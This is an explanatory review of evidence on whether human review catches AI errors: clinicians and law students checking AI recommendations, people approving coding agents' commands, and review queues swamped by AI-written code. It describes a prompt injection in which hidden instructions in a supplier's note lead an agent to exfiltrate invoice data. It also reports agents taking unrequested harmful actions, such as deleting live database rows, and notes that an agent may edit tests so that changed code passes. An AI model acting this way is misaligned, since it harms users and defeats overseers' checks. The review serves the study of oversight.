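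People who were more sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Picking reviewers on this basis alone would be rash, because attitudes to AI made no difference to how physicians prescribed in the study by Vinas and colleagues.

In the experiment, the AI's first three answers were all right for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. This had no real effect on how well they checked the next seven. That is somewhat reassuring about complacency, but only over short periods, since a clerk sees far more than three answers in a month.

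### Testing the remedies

Making reviewers form their own view first, the most obvious remedy, didn't help in the heart-sound experiment. In the last block, participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation ended up with 52% accuracy, against 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence that the method does harm, but it shows no sign of a benefit.

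Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the participants doubted themselves rather than the AI. Those who answered first became less confident in their initial answers as the experiment went on, even though these answers were as accurate as before. They had been told that the AI was 96% accurate, so they may have taken each disagreement as a sign that they were wrong. If so, reviewers need both a chance to answer first and some reason to trust that answer.

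A second trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, also compared the two orders, using a version of GPT customised to work with clinicians. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9.9 points higher than those using conventional resources, and clinicians who gave their own opinion first scored 6.8 points higher. The difference between the two AI groups was not statistically significant. The trial measured how much the AI helped with diagnosis, not how many planted errors people caught, so it is weaker evidence about review. Having doctors answer first may still be worthwhile, since Schlicker and colleagues think it may help them keep their diagnostic skills.

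Explanations have a poor record too. *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* (Solan, 2026) reports a randomised trial in which misleading AI explanations made junior students less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomised study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Showing the clinicians which parts of an image had influenced the AI did not significantly reduce that loss.

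Sánchez gives a plausible reason. Many explanations are approximations produced after the AI has reached its answer, and a persuasive one can raise trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. Clearer presentation can have the same effect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new display of an AI agent's work that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With it, people found errors faster and felt more confident in their decisions, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

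A reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the AI is right. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis and 40% of the time when it didn't, but their confidence did not track the AI's accuracy. The AI's developers now plan to show the model's certainty next to each suggestion.

The best evidence for showing reviewers uncertainty comes from a trial posted in June 2026. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw two "nudges". The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, meant to set realistic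 expectations. The second was a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation, shown with a coloured traffic light. This rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

The physicians who saw the traffic-light cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The estimate is imprecise, but it is one of the few positive results from a randomised test of a remedy. Reviewers can use the cues to decide where to focus, whereas explanations mostly give them reasons to agree with the AI.

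The trial can't separate the effects of the two cues. The traffic light also gave the physicians an assessment from three other AI systems, as well as directing their attention. It will help only with errors that those systems can detect, and planted errors may be easier for them to detect than errors that models make naturally.

General warnings take less effort, but studies conflict on whether they work. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* found, in experiments with made-up tissue samples, that warnings reduced how much of an AI's bias people adopted. But *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* cites a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which standard warnings barely changed medical students' diagnoses. Those students already gave ChatGPT's feedback little weight, so there may have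 been little reliance for the warning to reduce. An on-screen notice that AI can make mistakes is unlikely to help a clerk much after a year of seeing it every day.

### Where review worked

Reviewers do not always defer to AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists gave a second opinion on mammograms after either an AI or another radiologist had read them. They were about twice as likely to overturn a wrong opinion from the AI as a wrong one from a colleague. Sánchez describes an earlier experiment in which the same bad advice misled physicians about equally whether they were told it came from an AI or a human expert. Some apparent automation bias may therefore be a general tendency to follow advice, whatever its source.

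AI assistance can still help overall even when wrong prompts mislead readers. Sánchez also covers a Swedish breast screening trial of nearly 106,000 women, in which AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading by two radiologists. Readers with AI support can miss more of the cancers that the AI overlooks and still find more in total if it overlooks few.

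The clearest recent success outside medicine is in law. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles County on debt cases, in which the court can rule for the company claiming the debt if the debtor never responds. Staff must first check that the company's papers meet a list of legal requirements. They have about four minutes per case to review files of about 55 pages. The researchers audited 92 requests and found that six had defects serious enough to block a judgment, but the court had rejected none of the 92 on these grounds.

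The researchers built an AI assistant that recommends whether to find each requirement satisfied, and tested it with 66 law students. One group reviewed cases with it and the other without. The assisted students' accuracy on the average requirement was about 5.3 percentage points higher, and they took 26% less time. They followed some wrong recommendations that unaided students would have avoided, but caught most of the AI's mistakes.

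The students with the assistant also did well by Schlicker and colleagues' two standards. On six of the seven requirements, they were more accurate than both unaided students and the assistant alone. For example, when checking the date of the last payment and whether the claim was still in time, unaided students were right in 78% of cases, the assistant in 87% and the two together in 88%. The leads over the assistant alone were small, and the researchers did not show them to be statistically significant. On the seventh requirement, whether the company was asking for more than its original complaint allowed, the assistant alone was slightly better.

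Several conditions favoured the students. Every recommendation came with quotations or tables from the case file, and the students could open the original page with the passage highlighted. The software confirmed that each quotation appeared in the file before the AI could use it. A checklist divided each requirement into small yes-or-no questions. The students had 80 minutes of training with practice cases, then up to ten minutes per case, more than twice what court staff have.

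Both groups had the checklist, the training and the extra time, so these may explain why both did well, but they can't explain why the assisted students did better. The researchers didn't test the assistant without its quotations, so we don't know whether the quotations themselves helped. Still, time savings were generally largest for the requirements that had students searching through many pages, as one would expect if the quotations spared them the search. The quotations gave students something to check the AI against, which an explanation of its reasoning does not.

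An insurer could copy much of this. Next to the £640 offer, the screen could show the policy line that sets the limit and the laptop receipt, each with a separate question for the clerk about whether it supports the figure. This would help more with a wrong sum than with a missing fact, because the AI can't quote a document it has overlooked.

The students reviewed only 12 cases each, in a single evening session, so complacency had little chance to develop. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that people may come to rely on the assistant too much or too little over weeks and months. They are planning a year-long study with the court, which will be a much harder test of whether the students' results can last.

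## Does approving an AI agent's actions one by one work?

Approving each action lets a person stop an agent before it does harm, but people often fail to do so. In one experiment, 1,053 testers blocked only about one in seven clearly dangerous commands. People do better when they expect trouble and when the request clearly describes what will happen. They also seem more useful deciding what an agent should be doing than approving each step.

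### What a permission prompt asks

In a permission prompt, an agent proposes an action and waits for the user to approve or deny it. Most of the evidence on these prompts comes from coding agents. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked for approval by default before running commands or modifying files, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains.

The user typically sees the command and has to work out its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 study of 290 incident reports, gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Such uninformative requests contributed to 31 of the incidents.

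Agents can ask for approval very often. Trent (2026), in *One Prompt, Ten Commands*, reports that the security company BeyondTrust counted about 1.28 million shell commands that coding agents requested over four weeks, or nearly ten for each of about 132,000 user instructions. Not every command leads to a permission prompt, because agents run some harmless ones without asking and users can tell them to stop asking. Even so, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that developers must make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day in response to these prompts. If our insurer's agent asked ten times per claim, a clerk who handled 40 claims a day would have 400 requests to answer.

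### One dangerous command per session

In August 2026 Anthropic replaced these prompts, for most of its plans, with an automated check called auto mode, in which an AI model reviews actions and blocks those it classifies as risky. To compare the check with human approval, the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

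Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, since only the displayed text had changed. The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in this table follow from those.

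| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either a tester or the check could stop a command, together they would have stopped 943, six more than the check alone. Adding the testers would therefore have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. At their overall rate of 13.6%, they would have stopped about 16, so the commands that the software missed were probably harder for people to catch too. This calculation assumes that testers would behave the same way with the check running. They might instead look harder at a smaller number of requests, or relax because software had already approved them.

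Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows from approving many routine requests, would cause a decline like this. But fatigue can't explain most of the misses, because testers were already approving about 83% of the dangerous commands early on. Part of the decline may also arise because the people who reach 50 prompts are those who click fastest, as Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomised when the command appeared.

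The 13.6% detection rate may not hold for developers at work. Anthropic sells the product, commissioned the study and published the result to support a change it was making. The testers had nothing at stake, whereas a developer who might delete an employer's database has more reason to read the command. Some testers may also have correctly assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the testers or the software blocked safe ones.

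Still, people would have to do more than six times better than these testers to match the software on the same commands. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

### Does it help to expect danger?

People have blocked far more bad requests in experiments where such requests were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching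 ones.

*Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed 40,000 plays of a browser game in which players approve or deny a coding agent's commands under time pressure. The players knew that some commands were threats. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers each received 12 requests, half of them unsafe. The table shows results for the 20 volunteers who saw a conventional prompt.

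| Experiment | Bad requests among those shown | Bad requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One per session | 13.6% |
| Yan | 39% | 59.6% |
| Wauters | About 34% | About 66% |
| Hossain and colleagues | 50% | 45% |

The tasks differ too much for this table to prove that rare threats make people careless. For example, some of Yan's participants may have been happy to have a lounge pass. But the higher rates are a poor guide to ordinary work, where threats are rare, as Wauters acknowledges. Expecting danger also leads people to block safe commands. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

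### Telling the user what will happen

Users can't judge some requests from the approval prompt alone. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile suppliers' invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. To see the problem, the user needs to know what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

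The researchers compared four ways of presenting such requests, with 20 people using each.

| What the user saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
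| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence seemed to help further, but the adjusted difference from the full log was uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best display, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests and took twice as long as with the short description. At 33 seconds each, reviewing 200 requests would take almost two hours of the working day.

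Asking less often might recover some of that time, but Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that it would also make people answer more carefully. A second group of participants wrote rules in advance for whether the assistant could spend money, send information, delete things or read private data without asking, only with approval, or never. They saw 11 requests on average, compared with 18 for the group asked to approve every action, but they approved 67% of the overreaching requests they saw, compared with 40% in the other group.

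The comparison is imperfect because each participant's own rules determined which requests they saw, and Yan recruited some of the second group later. The participants may also have felt that their rules had already protected them, although they had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which left most of the decisions to them.

### How people use permission prompts at work

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% it reported in March. That figure alone doesn't show that users are careless, because if one request in a hundred deserved refusal, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%.

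The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than individual actions, which is plausible, since a plan describes the work in terms the user understands. But users may also have more reason to reject plans. They can turn down a sound plan because they prefer another approach, but they rarely have a preference about how an agent lists the files in a folder.

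Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 62% had either used a mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed. Of the 290 cases in the incident reports described above, 80 involved actions that users had let the agent approve automatically.

Frequent prompts can make review catch fewer errors, because people may stop reading the prompts or turn them off. Suppose a quarter of an office's dangerous commands arise in sessions without prompts, and its staff catch 13.6% of the rest. Human approval would then stop only about 10% of all the dangerous commands.

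Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make developers review actions more carefully. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 70% of developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which could have affected both how many problems they heard about and how carelessly they approved actions. Developers who worked on safety-critical systems also reported more careless approval than other developers for six of the seven types of action.

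Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in the code, less often approved destructive commands and requests to read secrets. These are self-reports, and careful people may simply be more likely to inspect diffs. But the result fits the finding that people make better decisions when they have something concrete to check.

Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm done in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions, and the accounts they came from had agreed to such use of their data. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions, the agent took a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database.

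These percentages are hard to interpret because they cover only flagged sessions. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, 50 of which involved serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 800 manual sessions and 2,000 automated ones, including all the harmful ones, serious harm would appear in about 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.5% of flagged automated ones, even though both modes were equally safe. Users also chose their own mode, and those working on live systems may have preferred to approve actions by hand. Manual approval did let some serious harm through, but the data don't establish that switching to auto mode would have cut it by more than half.

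### From approving to interrupting

People who use an agent for longer tend to supervise it differently. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of them. Among users with around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Yet experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

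Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy: people stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead. In the terms used here, they move from in the loop to on the loop. This may be right, but interruptions could rise without anybody paying more attention. Users who approve every action can correct the agent by refusing its next request, but once they turn the prompts off, they have to interrupt it. The figures also compare people with different amounts of experience, and those who disliked working this way may have given up before their 750th session.

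The reasons people interrupt an agent suggest where they are useful. The most common reason, at 32% of interruptions, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Similarly, 65% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 51% when it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% mentioned risky or destructive commands.

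This makes sense because users know what they want better than any automated check does. If the insurer's agent starts treating a theft claim as fire damage, a clerk can see the mistake in the plan without approving each file the agent opens. Software can answer many technical questions, such as whether a command will delete a shared folder, more reliably than a tired person can.

But interrupting an agent is little use against fast, irreversible actions. The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds, and a deletion can finish in under a second. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, so users also have fewer natural moments to check on it.

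Asking permission may still make sense before the few actions that nobody can undo. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public interface for developers were irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions a day would ask once or twice a day. The estimate is rough because an AI model classified the actions and often couldn't see what happened afterwards.

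Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. This advice seems odd given the testers' detection rate of 13.6%. It would make sense if engineers reviewing a few requests about a system they know well do much better than the testers, but the study didn't test that.

### Getting used to alarms

Eric Brandwine, a vice-president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argued in June 2026 that human approval fails because people get used to it. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that his argument rests on the "normalization of deviance", in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes the usual way of working.

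Brandwine expects people who approve an agent's actions to do a good job at first, then an okay one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. Brandwine compares them to a nurse in a hospital emergency room who responds to every alarm on the first day, becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms, and eventually fails to respond to a real emergency.

This is closer to complacency than to fatigue. A night's sleep should help a tired reviewer, but it won't break a habit built up over months. Anthropic's testers worked for a single session, so their decline from 17% to 5% can't show whether such habits form. The testers also didn't do a good job at the start. They may have brought bad habits from earlier work with agents, but Anthropic doesn't break down the results by experience.

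Approving requests without reading them properly can also be reasonable. If one request in a thousand is dangerous and reading each one properly takes 30 seconds, a user spends more than eight hours reading for every dangerous request found. That is a bad use of time if the agent can only edit a draft. If it can delete customer records, the eight hours may be worthwhile, but anyone would still struggle to stay alert through 999 harmless requests.

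Brandwine would instead make a named person responsible for each agent throughout its work, whether or not that person approves each step. Amazon's logs record that an agent acted on somebody's behalf, and whoever deployed the agent is responsible for any outage it causes. This gives people a reason to set agents up carefully, but it doesn't stop a bad command, so Amazon also limits what its agents can do. Amazon reportedly began requiring senior engineers to sign off on changes in March, though the company denies it. Such a requirement needn't conflict with Brandwine's view, because reviewing one finished change is different from answering hundreds of prompts.

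Brandwine argues from experience and analogy, and gives no measurements of how fast approvers get worse. The Anthropic study supports the claim that they get worse, but only within a session.

### Does overseeing agents wear down skill?

Mitchell and colleagues claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", with reviewers gradually losing their knowledge of how to do the job. This would be more worrying than tiredness or complacency, which leave that knowledge intact.

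The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge observed that as an automated system does more of the work, its human operators lose skill and awareness of what it is doing, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most. At the insurer, the agent might handle every ordinary claim for two years and then pass one it can't interpret to a clerk who is by then out of practice even with ordinary claims.

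Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents. Checking an agent requires attention, an understanding of what it is currently doing, and skill in the work itself. People maintain these abilities through practice, but the agent now does the work that provided it, and new staff may never develop the skill at all. Reviewers therefore get worse as they keep using agents, while the situations that require them to intervene become rarer and less familiar.

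The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback and may count a user's approval as a success. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries and oversimplified plans, which would make the next system harder to check.

Much of this is inference, because Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper with no new measurements. They cite research linking long use of automation to weaker critical thinking and vigilance, a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, and developers who describe feeling distant from the code they review. The essay study may show only that people make less effort when they have help, not that they lose an ability. The feedback loop is a hypothesis about what training could do.

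The fall in detection during Anthropic's sessions isn't evidence of skill loss either, because reviewers don't forget what a delete command does within 50 prompts. To measure skill loss, researchers would have to test rested reviewers with planted errors, let them work with agents for a year, and test them again alongside similar people who had kept doing the work themselves.

People might also adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent asks for authority to act partway through a plan that is already running. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt, because agents are changing so quickly. The higher interruption rate among experienced Claude Code users is slight evidence of adaptation, but it doesn't show whether they step in at the right moments.

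An employer needs to know whether a clerk is tired or has lost skill, because the remedies differ. A break may be enough for a clerk who is tired after 50 requests. A clerk who can no longer value a claim needs to practice without the agent, and Mitchell and colleagues propose regular practice of this kind as one of their remedies.

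## Can human review keep up with the volume of AI output?

Even a rested, skilled clerk can read only a limited number of letters a day. That is enough if the insurer receives as many claims as before and checking a letter is much quicker than writing one. It is not enough when AI makes it easy to produce more work, as has already happened in software. At one company that researchers studied during this change, the share of code changes that got any human review fell from 89% to 68%.

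### The arithmetic of a queue

Suppose a team can review 50 items a day, and items arrive at random at an average rate of a per day. The simplest model of a queue treats the team as a single reviewer whose time per item varies randomly. In that model, the average time T that an item spends waiting and under review is

T = 1/(50 − a) days

Multiplying T by a gives the average number of items waiting or under review.

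| Arrivals per day | Average time | Average number of items |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 days | 1 |
| 40 | 0.1 days | 4 |
| 48 | 0.5 days | 24 |
| 49 | 1 day | 49 |
| 50 or more | No limit | No limit |

If a team can review 50 items a day, going from 40 to 48 arrivals a day adds 20% to the work but makes each item take five times as long to get through review. This is because work arrives unevenly, and the team can't use spare time on a quiet day to review items that arrive on a busy one. With 60 arrivals a day, the backlog grows by ten items a day and reaches 200 after 20 working days.

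AI can increase the number of items arriving and also make each one slower to review. If each item takes 20% longer, the team's capacity drops from 50 a day to about 42. With 40 items still arriving each day, the average time then rises from 0.1 days to 0.6.

Once AI outputs arrive faster than reviewers can check them, the organisation has only four options: add reviewers, spend less time on each item, leave some items unreviewed, or have the AI produce less. Hurried reviewers usually miss more errors, and reviewers can't catch errors in items they skip.

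### What one company did with three times as much code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling engineers' output within a year by using AI. The company measured output in merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been added to the shared code, normally after colleagues review them. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

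When the company reached its target after ten months, AI was writing about 90% of pull requests. There were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share of pull requests with a comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%.

Applying these percentages to every 100 pull requests in early 2025 gives a rough picture of where the extra work went.

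| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Human review with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Human review without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the number that no human reviewed rose ninefold. Some reviewers who approved without comment may have read the code carefully, although with twice the load they probably read less closely on average.

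The company therefore used three of the four options at once, all except producing less. It also gave much of the review work to AI, which covered 84% of pull requests by the end, up from about 19%.

Human review did not get faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written human comments took more than about 63 hours from first draft to merging. That figure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. Overall times fell only because more pull requests were merged without written human comments.

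He and colleagues found evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They point out, however, that their measures miss undiscovered defects, outages and code that has become hard to maintain. The result also comes from one company with generous AI budgets. Still, it suggests that leaving a third of changes without human review does not necessarily cause obvious damage soon.

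### A study of 3.52 million code changes

*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) tracked 3.52 million code changes at a large technology company from April 2025 to April 2026. The researchers work at Google but don't name the company they studied. The company's tools recorded which code came from AI as developers wrote it, so the researchers didn't have to guess afterwards. AI's share of the code rose from 29% to 69% over the year.

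The researchers compared reviews of AI-generated and human-written changes in C++, a language common in software that has to run fast. A blocking thread is a reviewer's objection that the developer must resolve before submitting the change.

| Measure | AI-generated changes relative to human-written ones |
|---|---|
| Blocking threads | 1.92 times |
| Comments | 1.39 times |
| Rounds of review | 1.24 times |
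| Time to merge | 1.19 times |
| Failed builds | About 1.3 times |
| Reversions after release | About 0.9 times |

These review figures don't adjust for size, and the AI-generated changes were bigger, with a median of 89 changed lines against 33. They had 2.7 times as many lines but only 1.9 times as many blocking threads, so reviewers may have objected less often per line, perhaps because the code was better or because they skimmed the long changes. When He and colleagues adjusted for size, author and month, AI-written pull requests still drew about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merging. Size still matters for the review queue, though, because a large change takes up a reviewer's time whatever its quality per line.

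Tran and colleagues infer from the low reversion rate that tests and reviewers catch the fatal errors. Less serious problems got through. Over the year, computing costs grew about 5% more for functions written mostly by AI than for those written mostly by people, and memory use grew about 8% more. The researchers found no clear link between the length of a review and whether inefficient code passed it, so longer reviews might not have helped. The data combine several generations of AI tools, and current ones may write more efficient code.

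### Figures from vendors and surveys

Companies that sell software tools have published more alarming numbers. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) cites data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers. As teams went from low to high AI adoption, median review time rose 441.5%, and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose 31.3%. Osmani, a software engineer, warns that Faros sells products in this market.

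The 441.5% increase in the Faros data is hard to reconcile with the 20% increase that He and colleagues found, unless most of the larger increase is waiting time. In the queue above, a 20% rise in arrivals raises the average time by 400%, even though nobody reads more slowly. The Faros figure could therefore reflect overloaded teams more than code that is five times harder to review.

LinearB's *8 million pull requests reveal where engineering productivity breaks down* also identifies code review as the bottleneck, and LinearB, too, sells tools to software teams. The technology publisher O'Reilly describes data on 28 million automated workflows from CircleCI, whose product builds and tests code. Activity was very high in the branches where developers prepare changes, but flat or falling in the main branch, where finished code goes. A growing review queue could cause this pattern, but so could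 slow testing or slow product decisions.

A survey by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, gives less cause for concern. In *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026), 29% of respondents said reviews take longer with AI, 24% said they take less time and 47% saw no change. Among those who still required a person to review every line of AI code, 38% were spending more time on review than before. These figures are respondents' impressions, and the backlog of unreviewed changes can grow even if each review takes no longer than before.

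### Agents that wait for people

The shortage of attention is easiest to see at companies that run many agents. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, agents working interactively with Anthropic's employees worked six hours for every hour the employees did. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Checking it would take longer, and if output doubled, reading alone would fill the week.

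*Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, 华尔街见闻's Chinese account of the same research, also reports a fivefold increase in code submitted per engineer over six months.

Employees have responded with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", which includes building tools to show what agents are doing and monitoring whole pipelines of them. This moves people from checking individual outputs to a role on or over the loop. Meta-work still takes time, so an organisation that budgets only for reading finished work will underestimate the time supervision requires.

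*'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80% of delays in agent sessions come from agents waiting for a person. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) points out that Anthropic's report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. These waits are a problem only if the delayed work is worth more than the human review. An insurer, for example, wants an agent to wait for a clerk before paying a claim.

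### Two arguments that people can never keep up

Software companies could perhaps solve their problem by hiring more people or using better tools. Naito (2026) argues in *The Supervision Paradox* that in some fields the only solution is to limit AI output to what people can review. In these fields, errors have extremely serious consequences and no outside test can establish whether an output is right. People remain legally liable for the results, but each person can scrutinise only a limited amount, and competition keeps pushing AI output past that limit. Reviewers then approve work they haven't examined and mainly serve to take the blame. Naito expects this to persist unless output is limited, because neither liability nor human biology will change.

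Naito also expects reviewers to get worse as they read more AI text. Someone who reads it all day may come to treat its familiar style as a sign that nothing is wrong. More accurate models would add to the problem because reviewers would trust them more. Naito's proposals include limiting how many cases a reviewer handles each day, banning batch approvals, and regularly rotating reviewers between types of task.

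To show why greater accuracy may not be enough, Naito imagines a drug regulator that approves a harmful drug in 0.1% of applications. With 1,000 applications a year, one harmful drug gets through. If AI raises the number of applications to 100,000 and cuts the error rate to 0.01%, ten get through. The arithmetic is correct, but it leaves out the benefits of the other approved drugs, whose number might rise a hundredfold. People might still find ten harmful drugs a year intolerable, but judging that requires weighing the benefits as well as the harm.

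Naito's argument also falls short of its conclusion that use of AI in these fields will shrink as AI improves. A limit set at review capacity would hold use steady. Use would shrink only if reviewers got worse, and Naito supports that with a plausible mechanism and related studies but no long-term measurements. Biology limits how much one person can read, but an organisation can hire more people, as He and colleagues' company did.

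Hiring takes time, however, and no patent office can train examiners fast enough to match a surge like the one in Naito's real-world example. Japan's patent office received about 82,000 applications in December 2025, roughly 2.7 times as many as the month before, as AI made drafting them much cheaper.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, the policing paper that calls it incoherent to promise both savings and oversight, makes an argument that would apply even if officers had few outputs to review. To find a mistake in an AI's summary of witness statements, an officer must either already know what a correct summary would contain, in which case the AI was unnecessary, or work it out, which repeats the task the AI was supposed to take over.

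### When checking is quicker than doing

This dilemma is much weaker for the insurer's clerk, because checking a letter takes less time than writing one. Suppose the clerk needs 20 minutes to write a letter and 5 minutes to check an AI's draft against the policy, and has to rewrite one draft in ten. The average letter then takes 5 + 0.1 × 20 = 7 minutes.

An insurer's ten clerks each used to write 20 letters a day, for a total of 200. At seven minutes a letter, four clerks could review all 200 with a little capacity to spare, which would free up the other six. Three clerks could review only about 171 letters a day, so the backlog would grow by about 29 a day.

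AI saves little time when the reviewer has to read everything the AI read. If a detective needs three hours to read the witness statements and half an hour to write the summary, checking an AI's summary for omissions still takes about three hours, so the AI saves at most half an hour out of three and a half. The policing paper is nearly right about this sort of work.

Good tools can move work from one category to the other. In the Los Angeles court experiment, an AI assistant that quoted the relevant passages made law students faster and more accurate. But they spent only 26% less time per case, which would let the same staff handle about 35% more cases. That would have been far short of what a company with three times as many pull requests needed.

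### Letting tests and plans do some of the work

Software teams can also stop reading every line. LeadDev describes a shift towards reviewing plans, constraints and acceptance criteria before the AI writes any code. Osmani gives the extreme example of Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone and ships around 40 pull requests a day. Chen writes detailed plans, runs 20 to 30 agents at once, and has largely stopped reviewing the code. An automated gate checks each change before it is merged, and Chen steps in when an agent gets stuck. Osmani says few teams could copy this safely, because most have many users or an old system that behaves in unexpected ways.

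Plans, like tests, can't reveal a problem with a requirement that nobody thought to write down. An agent may also change what a program does and then edit the test to match, so Osmani advises reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to code.

Automated feedback can also remove problems before a reviewer sees them, though the one experiment cited here found a modest effect. When Tran and colleagues told a coding agent which kinds of inefficiency to avoid, its code for 50 test functions triggered about 11% fewer warnings about them.

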